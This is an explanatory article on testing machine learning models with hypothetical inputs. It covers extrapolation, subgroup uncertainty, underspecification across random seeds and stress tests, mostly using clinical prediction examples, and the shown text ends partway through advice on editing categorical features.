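# Testing machine learning models with simulated and hypothetical inputs: what they show that held-out data cannot

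## What a hypothetical input is

A machine learning model is a program that takes a description of a case and makes a prediction, using a rule learned from past cases. People usually test a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. They can also test it with a hypothetical input, which is a made-up case whose values a person or a program chooses to see what the model predicts.

The standard example is a fictional patient. An analyst has a model, trained on health records, that estimates the risk of diabetes, and a screen with a slider for each value: age, body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and so on. Moving a slider changes the patient, and the risk score changes with it. Perer, in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, a set of slides on visual tools for clinical data, shows a toy version. A patient with seven diabetes diagnoses, a BMI of 22 and a glucose level of 160 gets a score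 of 0.95. Lower the BMI to 20 and the glucose to 140, and the score drops to 0.45. (The toy model's other two features are teeth and eyebrows.)

Such controls have since spread beyond data analysts. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists "what-if analysis" among the recurring designs in tools for health professionals. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) gave 15 lay people such a control, which let them change the age, weight and smoking status of a sample patient. One of them lowered the weight and saw the predicted diabetes risk go up. The increase could be a fault in the model or an artefact of an odd combination of values, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

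### The model, its features and its labels

A model is a function f. Its input x is a list of feature values, such as age, BMI and glucose, and its output f(x) is the prediction, here a risk between 0 and 1. The label y is what happened to the patient. Training adjusts f on pairs of x and y until the predictions fit the labels reasonably well. The analyst keeps other pairs as held-out data and uses them afterwards to measure the error. The values in this table are made up for illustration.

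| Case | Age | BMI | Glucose (mg/dL) | Diabetes within five years (label) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 23 | 88 | no | training |
| 2 | 57 | 29 | 109 | no | training |
| 3 | 61 | 34 | 118 | yes | training |
| 4 | 68 | 31 | 121 | yes | held-out |
| 5 | 68 | 31 | 90 | none exists | hypothetical |

Case 5 is case 4 with glucose lowered from 121 to 90. The model handles both in the same way. If f(68, 31, 121) is 0.70, the analyst can compare that with the recorded "yes" and measure the error. If f(68, 31, 90) is 0.35, the analyst has no outcome to compare it with, because case 5 isn't a real patient whom someone followed for five years.

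*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) divides the data that people can feed to a model into training data, test data (its term for held-out data) and simulated data. It defines simulated data as synthetic data created "by letting the user specify its properties", so such data may belong to neither of the other two sets. Its example is the fictional patient whose values the user sets with sliders in an interface named Prospector. The paper notes that simulated data was much less common than the other two types and describes it as a promising direction. "Hypothetical input" is a slightly broader term because it also covers cases whose values a program chooses.

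The same paper distinguishes three ways of watching a model from outside, without opening it up:

- **Item to outcome.** The analyst makes or picks a whole case and looks at the prediction for it.
- **Single feature to outcome.** The analyst follows one feature through its values and looks at how the predictions move.
- **Multiple features to outcome.** The analyst looks at how many features together relate to the predictions.

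Whether to examine one feature or many is a separate choice from whether to use real or hypothetical cases. Krause and colleagues illustrated the many-features approach with a display that groups recorded patients by their medications, so every case in it is real. Their one-feature example was partial dependence, which starts from real records but overwrites the chosen feature in every one before the model makes its predictions. Nearly all the cases behind the curve are therefore hypothetical, though a reader may not notice.

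### Four kinds of case that are easy to confuse

People use "synthetic", "simulated" and "edge case" loosely. This matters because the inputs these terms describe differ in whether anyone knows the right answer and whether they could exist.

| Kind of case | Label | Sure to be plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| A real record with some values edited | only for the record before the edit | no |
| A case invented from nothing | none | no |
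| A case drawn from a generator | none observed, though the generator may supply one | no |
| A rare real case | recorded | nearly, apart from recording errors |

An edited record can be unrealistic even though most of its values come from a real person, because features are often correlated. In the interface that Ngai and colleagues built, cholesterol stayed fixed when a participant changed the weight, and they warn that the result may be unlike anything in the training data. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* gives the same warning about blood pressure and heart rate. The original label can't be reused for the edited record either, since a man who had a heart attack at a blood pressure of 160 might not have had one at 120.

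A tester who invents a case from scratch controls every value in it, but nothing ties the case to a real one. In *Variation among cardiovascular risk calculators in relative risk increases*, Allan, Nouri and colleagues (2015) gave each of seven risk factors a low and a high value, such as age 50 or 70 and systolic blood pressure 120 or 160, and combined them in every possible way to get 2⁷ = 128 hypothetical patients. They ran these patients through 16 published heart-risk calculators. Among patients without diabetes, raising blood pressure from 120 to 160 increased the estimated risk by an average of 16% in one calculator and 124% in another. Showing that the calculators gave different estimates for the same patients required no labels, because the finding holds whichever calculator is right. However, using every combination gives the rarest one the same weight as the most common, so averages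 over the 128 patients are not averages over any real population.

A generator is a program that produces many cases with stated properties, often after learning from real data. Even then, it can still produce nonsensical cases. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, trained seven generators on German cancer registry records. In the real records, certain diagnoses never occur with the wrong sex, but 8% of the worst generator's records broke that rule. Only one generator broke none of the rules they checked, and it failed to produce about a quarter of the pairs of values found in the real records.

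Escudié and colleagues also distinguish possible cases that a dataset may lack, such as a man with breast cancer, from errors, such as a woman with prostate cancer. Absence from the data is therefore weak evidence that a case is impossible. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* illustrates this with a record of a 121-year-old woman, which is almost certainly an outlier even though a French woman lived to 122.

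Rare real cases are the only one of the four types with an observed outcome, so an analyst who can find enough of them should usually prefer them. But an unusual record may be fake or wrong. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, point out that most hospital databases contain "test patients", whom staff created to try out new software. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* reports 196 probable errors in height or weight, 0.13% of all visit records, some of them apparently made by a clerk who swapped the two numbers. Sometimes a record that looks absurd is correct. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, worked with records of two million male patients, 69 of whom had a history of postnatal depression. A crude plausibility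 filter would have removed these patients, but their records were possible because the field that listed them as male holds gender, not sex.

### What the model does, and what would happen in the world

When the weight slider gave an unexpected result, a participant in the study by Ngai and colleagues asked, "Is that true? I'm probably gonna look it up now". Looking it up is a good instinct, because the question was about diabetes and the slider had only shown something about the model.

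Probing a model with a hypothetical input x′ gives its output f(x′), a fact about the model that anyone can check by running it again. Questions about the world come in two distinct forms. The first is how often people with the values x′ develop the disease, written E[Y | X = x′], the average outcome Y among those people. The second is what would happen to a particular person if somebody changed a value, for instance by prescribing a drug. Sperrin and colleagues write this as E[Y(a) | X], where Y(a) is the outcome under intervention a.

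Training moves a model towards the first of these quantities, because the best possible predictor under the usual squared-error measure is E[Y | X] itself (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*). So a very good model, probed where it has plenty of data, does give information about people who happen to have the values x′. But even a perfect model gives only an association, and inferring the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions.

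The gap can reverse the answer. Sperrin and colleagues invented a patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model put her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15.32% with the input for blood-pressure drugs set to "no" and at 17.68% with it set to "yes". Someone who read these figures as advice would conclude that Jane should avoid the drugs. When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at a value from earlier evidence on treatment, the risks became 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. The ordinary model's predictions matched recorded outcomes well. In the records, taking the drugs can be a sign of other things about a patient that raise risk, and a model that only has to predict will use that association.

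Sometimes a person needs an answer to the question about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among the features, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that respects them. For a model of loan default, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations, because that ranking credits only features the model uses. This ranking is the useful one for a refused applicant, who is dealing with the bank's model. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and tried to recover the 40. The ranking that respected correlations did better at this, which suits a biologist who wants to find the genes and has no particular interest in one fitted model.

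Freiesleben and colleagues call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and say that they "must not be conflated". An auditor may reasonably want to know how a model behaves on a combination of values that no patient could have, for example because a typing error might produce it. But a scientist can learn nothing about patients from that test.

### Support and extrapolation

Whether f(x′) is any guide to real people depends a good deal on where x′ lies relative to the data. For example, a model might have two features, height and weight, and be trained on records of adults between 145 and 200 cm tall who weigh between 38 and 140 kg. On a chart the records form a slanting band, since taller people tend to weigh more. A height of 200 cm and a weight of 38 kg each occur in the data, but together they give a BMI of 9.5 and a point in an empty corner of the chart. *Quality of Hospital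 Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* treats any BMI below 10 as a probable error.

The band is the support, the region of feature combinations in which real cases occur. The prediction in the empty corner is extrapolation. The function still returns a number there, but there were no training records in that region to correct it. The number is a by-product of the kind of model and how it fitted the records elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

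Checking that each slider stays within its own range is therefore not enough. A stricter test is whether the input falls inside the convex hull of the data, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points on the chart. This test rules out the very tall person who weighs 38 kilograms. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it can also mislead, because a point inside the hull may lie in a sparse region while a point just outside has close neighbours. Suppose the features are age and blood pressure, and all the records come from a children's ward and a geriatric clinic. A 45-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 is plausible and falls inside the hull, but the model's prediction for her is still extrapolation because the records include no one like her.

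Estimates become gradually less reliable as data gets sparser. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a neural network to predict pupils' mathematics grades and traced how the prediction varied with their Portuguese grade, on a scale from 0 to 20. The uncertainty band was narrow between 8 and 17. Some pupils had grades outside that range, but so few that the band widened until the true average could have been well away from the curve.

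The chart is not a reliable guide when there are many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, randomly projected the pixels of handwritten digits to fewer dimensions and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of 50,000 training images. The share was 83% in 10 dimensions, 12% in 20 and almost zero in 30. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, the number of records needed to keep new cases inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of features. For 100 features, that is about eleven trillion records. With that many features, ordinary held-out cases also lie outside the hull, and models often predict them well, so being outside the hull is almost no objection to a hypothetical patient whose health record has hundreds of columns. It is more useful to check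 how near the closest real records are and whether the patient's values fit together.

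## What a held-out test leaves unmeasured

A held-out test measures a model only on the kinds of input that appear in the records. If a model is right about 8,000 of 10,000 patient records held out at random, its measured accuracy is 0.8. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004. The analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the model will be right for between 79% and 81% of future patients from the same source.

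A held-out test gives a very good estimate of a model's average performance across all patients, but it leaves much unknown about how the model performs on particular patients.

### Groups with few records

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 records come from women over 90 with kidney disease, and that the model's true accuracy for them is also 0.8. The same formula, with 20 in place of 10,000, gives a standard error of about 0.09. An analyst who sees 16 correct predictions out of 20 can't rule out a true accuracy of 0.57 or 0.94. Even if the model got all 20 wrong, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.0016, less than half its standard error.

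Real test sets of this size have the same problem. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) held out 9,806 patients to test models that predict death within 30 days of entering intensive care. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. One model's AUROC was 0.897 for all patients (95% interval 0.888 to 0.906). For the 348 Hispanic or Latino patients, of whom about 28 died, it was 0.878 (95% interval 0.808 to 0.937). The model may therefore work better for Hispanic or Latino patients than for the rest, or much worse.

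An audit can easily pass a model that fails too often on a small subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system with a permitted failure rate of 5%. The system fails on 15% of cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of all cases, and on 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.13%. A random audit of 400 cases certifies the system with probability 0.849, and increasing the sample to 1,600 makes certification almost certain. The audit of 400 contains about four cases from the subgroup. A random audit would need 31,200 cases, 312 of them from the subgroup, to have an 80% chance of certifying a subgroup whose failure rate is acceptable.

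Verdicts on small groups can also change for reasons unrelated to the group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) repeated the random split into training and test data 20 times. For one small group, a common rule that flags any gap above 0.1 in the rate of positive predictions showed a violation in roughly half of the splits. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), the smaller group in one racial comparison had 31 hospital readmissions, from 24 patients. The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had left uncertain, 6 changed, while none of the 43 settled verdicts did.

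### Regions with no records

Sometimes the test set has no records of the relevant kind. If a fraction p of all patients fall in some region of feature combinations, the chance that 10,000 random records all miss it is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. An analyst who finds no records in the region can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 patients in 10,000 belong there. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/n for n records.) In a health system with a million patients, that could still be 300 people for whom the test gives no information about the model's error.

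This limit applies to a single region that the analyst picked in advance. When records have dozens of features, the number of possible combinations of values is enormous, and nearly all of them are missing from any test set. Each missing combination may be very rare, but together they may account for a large share of future patients.

A short proof shows why the overall score is so insensitive to rare regions. Take two classifiers, f and g, that make the same prediction everywhere except in a region R, which contains a fraction p of patients. Outside R they are right about the same patients and wrong about the same patients, so that part of their accuracy cancels:

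accuracy(f) − accuracy(g) = P(f is right and X is in R) − P(g is right and X is in R)

Each probability on the right lies between 0 and p, the chance of being in R, so the two accuracies differ by at most p. Even if f were right about everyone in R and g were wrong about all of them, their accuracies would differ by only 0.0003 when p is 0.0003, well below the standard error of 0.004.

Comparing the two models record by record is more sensitive, because the noise from outside R cancels too. But a test set of 10,000 would contain only about three records from R. Even if f got all three right and g got all three wrong, the evidence would be weak, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The analyst also usually has only one of the two models and doesn't know where R is.

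The proof relies on a limit to how much one case can lower accuracy. It fails for measures without that limit, such as squared error in days of hospital stay, where a single absurd prediction can ruin the average. These measures can reveal large errors in a rare region, provided at least one held-out record falls in it.

### Flaws that training and held-out records share

A random split is meant to make the held-out records as similar to the training records as possible, so any flaw in how people collected the data ends up in both sets. For instance, if a program swaps two measurements as it builds the dataset, it swaps them in the test records too.

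*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was an excellent predictor in the training images and just as good in held-out images from the same clinics. Ink would be useless as a predictor in a clinic that ran the model before doctors marked the lesions.

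Health records contain many traces of this kind. In the intensive-care data that Ismukhamedova and colleagues used, 1,211 stays had a discharge summary dated within the first six hours. Staff had filed 98.6% of these summaries later, and 34.85% of these patients died, compared with 12.02% overall. A model with access to the summaries would have used information recorded later, and its held-out score would have been misleadingly high. The researchers left the summaries out. They also removed total length of stay, which nobody knows at admission. When they put that field back in a test at another hospital, the AUROC for death within 48 hours rose from 0.78 to 0.94, because a patient who dies within two days has a short stay.

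Other signals are harder to classify as flaws. The same team fitted a simple linear model using only counts of how often staff had measured each quantity. Its AUROC was 0.790, about the same as the 0.793 of SAPS-II, an established severity score. The counts are informative because nurses check unstable patients more often. But they also depend on one hospital's habits, and testing on held-out patients from that hospital doesn't measure how much worse a model would perform where habits differ.

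Not every shared flaw distorts the score much. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, found that 31 of their 366 test photographs of retinas had near-identical copies in the data used to build the model. Removing these and two other duplicates changed the model's agreement with the reference grades only from 0.873 to 0.866, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They learned this by searching for copies, which the original score gave them no reason to do.

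### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary training produces something very like two models that differ only in some rare region. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other data. Which model the procedure returns may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the training records.

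The ink problem has a different cause. A model had to use the ink to get the best possible score on those images, so every well-trained model would share the defect. When a problem is underspecified, a model without the defect may score just as well, so the held-out test gives no reason to prefer it.

The simplest example in the paper is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can determine this difference, but not β and D separately. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and 12% with the second. In the paper's own simulation, two sets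 of values that fitted the early data identically gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

Even simple models can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different variants from each group with almost no loss of accuracy. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants in a large research database, but their scores varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on the British data was little better than picking one at random for non-British participants.

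### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues used what they call stress tests to expose such differences. These tests check a model on inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, and a later prostate cancer study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), adopts their list.

A stratified test divides the held-out data by some feature and compares the model's performance across the parts. It needs no new data or labels, but its results are unreliable for groups with few examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained a model for skin conditions ten times and compared its accuracy across skin types. For two skin types, accuracy varied more between the ten models than overall accuracy did. For one of them, with 437 images, chance could easily account for the extra variation (p = 0.29). For the other, with 798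 images, the extra variation was harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), though the researchers called this analysis exploratory.

A shifted test measures performance on a dataset that differs from the training data in a specific way. The tester can collect new cases, for example with another instrument, or alter existing ones in a way that should leave the label unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times. On ordinary test images, its accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

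In a contrastive test, the tester changes an individual input and checks whether the output changes as it should, so no label is necessary. For example, a language model that scores how similar two sentences are should give "a doctor is walking" the same score with "a man is walking" as with "a woman is walking". Across 100 models that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation between the difference in these two scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The fictional patient with sliders is also a contrastive test, but usually with one base case and no expected result written down beforehand.

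### The kidney and retina experiments of 2020

The paper's health-records experiment used an existing model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients between 2011 and 2015, divided into six-hour blocks. The researchers trained the model 15 times, using five random seeds for each of three types of neural network. On held-out data, all 15 versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model finds rare events without too many false alarms.

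Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning, as part of a large routine panel of tests. Patients who need closer monitoring may also have it measured at other hours, often in a smaller panel, so a model can learn to infer risk from the timing of the tests. To test for this, the researchers moved each patient's history in the held-out records to a different time of day. In another version, they also deleted every blood test outside a small standard panel.

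Every edited record was a hypothetical input. If the models had relied on physiology alone, the edits should have made little difference, but the scores fell and spread out, most of all when the researchers made both edits. Of two models that differed only in their random seeds, one was affected far more than the other. The decisions that flipped in one model were also mostly for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

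The researchers acknowledged that the edits also affected medically relevant information. Kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted tests carried some information about the patients, so part of the fall in performance may have been reasonable. But this doesn't explain why models with the same training differed in how much they relied on the timetable. In a preliminary run, a model trained without the time stamp did just as well on held-out data, so the training procedure could have produced a good model that did not use the time of day.

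In the retina experiment, the researchers trained ten versions of a model to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They tested them on photographs from four types of camera that had appeared in the training data and a fifth that had not. The ten models' performance varied more on the new camera than on the familiar ones. Some extra variation was expected, because there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but a test that allowed for the difference in size still gave p = 0.007. Two of the models gave about equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities differed markedly for the new one. This is decent evidence, though it comes from ten models and one unfamiliar camera.

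### Replications and revisions since then

The models in those experiments are now old, but researchers keep finding the same pattern in newer ones. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model with six different seeds and measured the percentage of words it got wrong. The table compares their result with those of the intensive-care and retina studies from the same year.

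| Study | Models compared | Spread on held-out data | Spread on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginjala and colleagues | six seeds | 0.04 points of word error | 8.57 points |
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | five variants, each an average of five seeds | 0.0008 AUROC | 0.031 in a Swiss hospital; 0.005 and 0.003 in two US datasets |
| Boumeshed and colleagues | four seeds | agreement 0.882, standard deviation 0.009 | agreement 0.410, standard deviation 0.057 |

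In the speech study, the seed with the best held-out score did worst on the outside recordings. The intensive-care results are more mixed, because the five variants diverged on the Swiss data but hardly at all on the two American datasets. Models with equal held-out scores can behave differently on other data, but they don't always.

The retina study is mainly evidence of a general drop in performance on outside data. Its four models varied more on the outside photographs, but all four also did far worse there, and the average fall of 0.47 is about eight times the standard deviation between seeds. Choosing a better seed would not have solved the problem, because even the model that did best on the outside data missed roughly two out of three patients who needed a referral. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar general drop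 in models that read chest X-rays.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so most of their advantage was chance success on the first set of images. Jordan estimated that the true variance in accuracy between runs was about a twentieth of the variance visible on the test set. A modest spread in held-out scores between seeds is therefore mostly sampling error and not evidence that one model is better than another. He found exceptions when training was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data, the case D'Amour and colleagues had studied.

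This bears on a proposal from Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. When someone claims that model A beats model B, they would add the variance between seeds to the usual sampling variance:

SE² = SE²(test set) + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

Here δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The added terms don't shrink as the test set grows, so if δ is 0.01 for both models, A has to win by about 2.3 percentage points to keep the risk of a false claim below 5%, even with unlimited test data. But the estimates of δ came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so by Jordan's argument some of that spread is sampling error already included in the formula. Sanchez and colleagues think they may be overestimating the problem for large test sets.

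Models with equal scores can also give different predictions for ordinary held-out cases. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 medical image classifiers for their main experiments, 50 for each combination of dataset and network type. Within each set of 50, only the starting values of the last layer differed. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best model in their set. But the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers. An image counted if even one of the 50 models differed from the rest, so the 50% is not the chance that two models disagree. The disagreements were concentrated in hard cases. A team that trains several models can therefore find many of the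 doubtful cases without hypothetical inputs and refer them to a doctor.

### What more real data can fix

Held-out data have labels, which invented cases lack, and accuracy on held-out data weights each kind of error by how often it occurs. A fault that affects 3 patients in 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.0003, and a team that spends a month on it may be neglecting a fault that affects hundreds. This argument is weaker when some errors are more harmful than others, since three fatal doses matter more than thirty needless check-ups. And much of the evidence from D'Amour and colleagues came from real, labelled cases, such as photographs from another camera.

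More real data also make estimates for small groups more precise. Reducing the standard error for the women over 90 from 0.09 to 0.02 takes 400 of their records. A random sample would have to contain 200,000 patients to include that many, but an analyst can search the archive for just those 400. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) presents a way to find patient groups in which models of similar overall quality disagree, which can help an analyst decide where to look first. When there are too few real cases, some testers generate synthetic ones.

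A larger random sample also works for thinly populated regions, but slowly. If a million records included none from the region, the limit would fall from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in a million.

In a study of underspecification, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, with equal numbers for each accent. The sampling interval around their measure of inequality between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. They could measure each model more precisely, but the models still differed. More training data, and more varied training data, reduced the differences between seeds on most measures but did not remove them.

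Data from the place where a model will be used can recover some of the performance it loses there. The main eye disease grading model tested by Boumeshed and colleagues had an agreement of 0.873 on its original source but 0.455 on an outside dataset. When they used labels from the outside dataset to reset the thresholds between grades, agreement rose to 0.583.

Some gaps remain no matter how many random records the analyst holds out from the same source. If the source never supplies a certain kind of case, two models that differ only on such cases will tie on a test set of any size. For example, the records cannot include images from a camera that no clinic has bought yet or the effects of a drug that no patient has taken. A larger sample also cannot expose a fault in how the source records its patients, because each new record has the same fault.

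Selection is a particularly difficult problem because it can also distort comparisons between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that when selection makes the data unrepresentative, measuring performance group by group may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. For example, if a hospital learns the outcome only for patients who return for a check-up, another 100,000 records with known outcomes would still leave out everyone who didn't return.

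## Building a case and varying it

When a case won't appear in more records from the same source, a tester can make it by hand and run the model on it. The tester usually writes down the question first, then chooses a base case, changes one value, and reruns the model before changing several values together.

### Writing down the question

A testable question specifies a patient, a change and an output to watch. For example, one could ask how the predicted risk for a 61-year-old with a BMI of 34 changes if glucose goes from 90 to 125 and everything else stays the same. "Does the model handle glucose properly?" is too vague to test. It also helps to note the expected direction in advance, because almost any result can look reasonable once you have seen it.

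Different what-if questions need different procedures. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 papers on interactive tools and found five kinds of question. Their grammar of what-if analysis, also called PRAXA, describes each kind as a user action paired with a system response.

| Kind of question | What happens | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | the user changes input values and the system reruns the model | What happens to diabetes risk if BMI falls? | 49% |
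| Model parameter sensitivity | the user changes numbers inside the model and the system reruns it | What if the model gave more weight to the word "not"? | 19% |
| Goal seek | the user sets a target and the system searches for inputs that reach it | What would get this loan approved? | 17% |
| Variable importance | the system ranks the features, or the user reweights them and the system retrains the model | Which features matter most for predicted income? | 19% |
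| Scenario comparison | the system produces several cases and the user compares them | Which car and commute give the lowest emissions? | 19% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers support several kinds. The names for these analyses do little to distinguish them, since "sensitivity analysis", "perturbation-driven exploration" and "forward mapping" can all mean changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The fictional patient with sliders is an example of input sensitivity.

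Careful readers can disagree about what a what-if question means. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, collected 405 such questions about five datasets, most of them on marketing and customers. They split each question into six parts: the subset of records, the output, the change to the inputs, any limits on the answer, the goal, and the kind of analysis. Two people filled in the parts independently and disagreed on 179 questions. One question was how the probability of leaving a bank varies between customers with one product and customers with three. An analyst could answer it by comparing two groups of real customers, or by setting the number of products to one and then three for the same customers. The two answers may differ, because people who hold three products also differ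 in other ways. Analysts can notice this ambiguity with little effort by filling in the six parts before they start.

### Choosing a base case

A real record is usually the best starting point. Its values occurred together in one person, so any contradiction in the edited case must come from the edit or from an error already in the record. It also has a label, so the tester can at least check whether the model was right about the unedited record. But one patient may be unusual in ways that affect the result.

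A typical record shows how the model behaves where most patients are. But a record made of averages may describe a patient who couldn't exist, such as one who is 48% male and has 1.7 children. Medians avoid most of the fractions, but the median BMI usually doesn't exactly match the BMI calculated from the median height and weight. Using the real record closest to the averages solves both problems.

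A record near the decision threshold is useful for studying decisions, since small edits there can change the outcome. Those edits can also make a feature look more important than it would elsewhere. In a logistic regression, each feature adds to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the model converts into a probability p. An edit that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.50 to 0.62 but a risk of 0.95 only to 0.97, even though the model uses the feature in the same way for both patients. A tester comparing edits across base cases should compare the log-odds as well as the probabilities.

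A record on which two models disagree is a natural starting point for comparing them. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) started the main example in *The What-If Tool* from one. Such records are easy to find on a chart that plots one model's scores against the other's, because they lie far from the diagonal.

However it is chosen, a single base case shows only how the model behaves on inputs close to it. If a tester picks a record because its score looks strange, the result does not show how common that behaviour is. Making the same edit to a few dozen randomly chosen records gives a rough estimate.

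### Changing one value

The tester should first run the base case unchanged. If the score differs from the one on file, the test setup does not feed the model the way the live system does, and later comparisons are unreliable. Next, the tester changes only one value, reruns the model and records the change in score, f(x′) − f(x).

A single edit that does not change the score is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, so it helps to try changes of several sizes. Many models of tabular data consist of decision trees, which compare each value with fixed cut-offs. If the only glucose cut-offs in such a model are 100 and 126, raising glucose from 105 to 120 has no effect, but raising it from 124 to 127 may have a large one. If the score stays flat across the whole range for many records, the feature may not be reaching the model. One user of the What-If Tool found such a fault this way.

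Three types of value need special care.

**Missing values.** A missing value can mean something different from any measured value. Krause and colleagues show a model whose predicted risk should have risen with glucose but dipped sharply at the average glucose level. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and the software had filled each gap with the average, so at that value the model had mostly learned from patients whose glucose was unknown. A tester who chose the average as a "normal" value for a fictional patient would get a score for an unmeasured patient. Before editing, the tester therefore needs to find out how the system fills gaps and whether a separate column records that a value was missing. If so, that column has to change along with the value.

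Deleting a value is a valid way to test what happens when a measurement is absent, but *Edit a Datapoint*, a guide from PAIR, the Google research group behind the What-If Tool, warns that some models behave incorrectly unless their makers have set them up for missing values. A zero may also stand for a missing value. In the toy data on Perer's slides, two of the eight patients have a glucose level of 0, which no living person could have, so the test is presumably missing.

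**Categories.** Most models receive a category as numbers. A common method gives each possible value its own column, so smoking status becomes three columns, "never", "former" and "current", with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A tester who sets "current" to 1 must also set "never" to 0, or the input will describe a patient who smokes and has never smoked. If the system stores categories as codes, such as 1 for a promotional email and 2 for a transactional one, a slider must not stop at 1.5, which matches no category. Missing values can also cause problems. The Python library scikit-learn, which is widely used, raises an error if a tester asks it to sweep a feature that mixes text categories with missing values.

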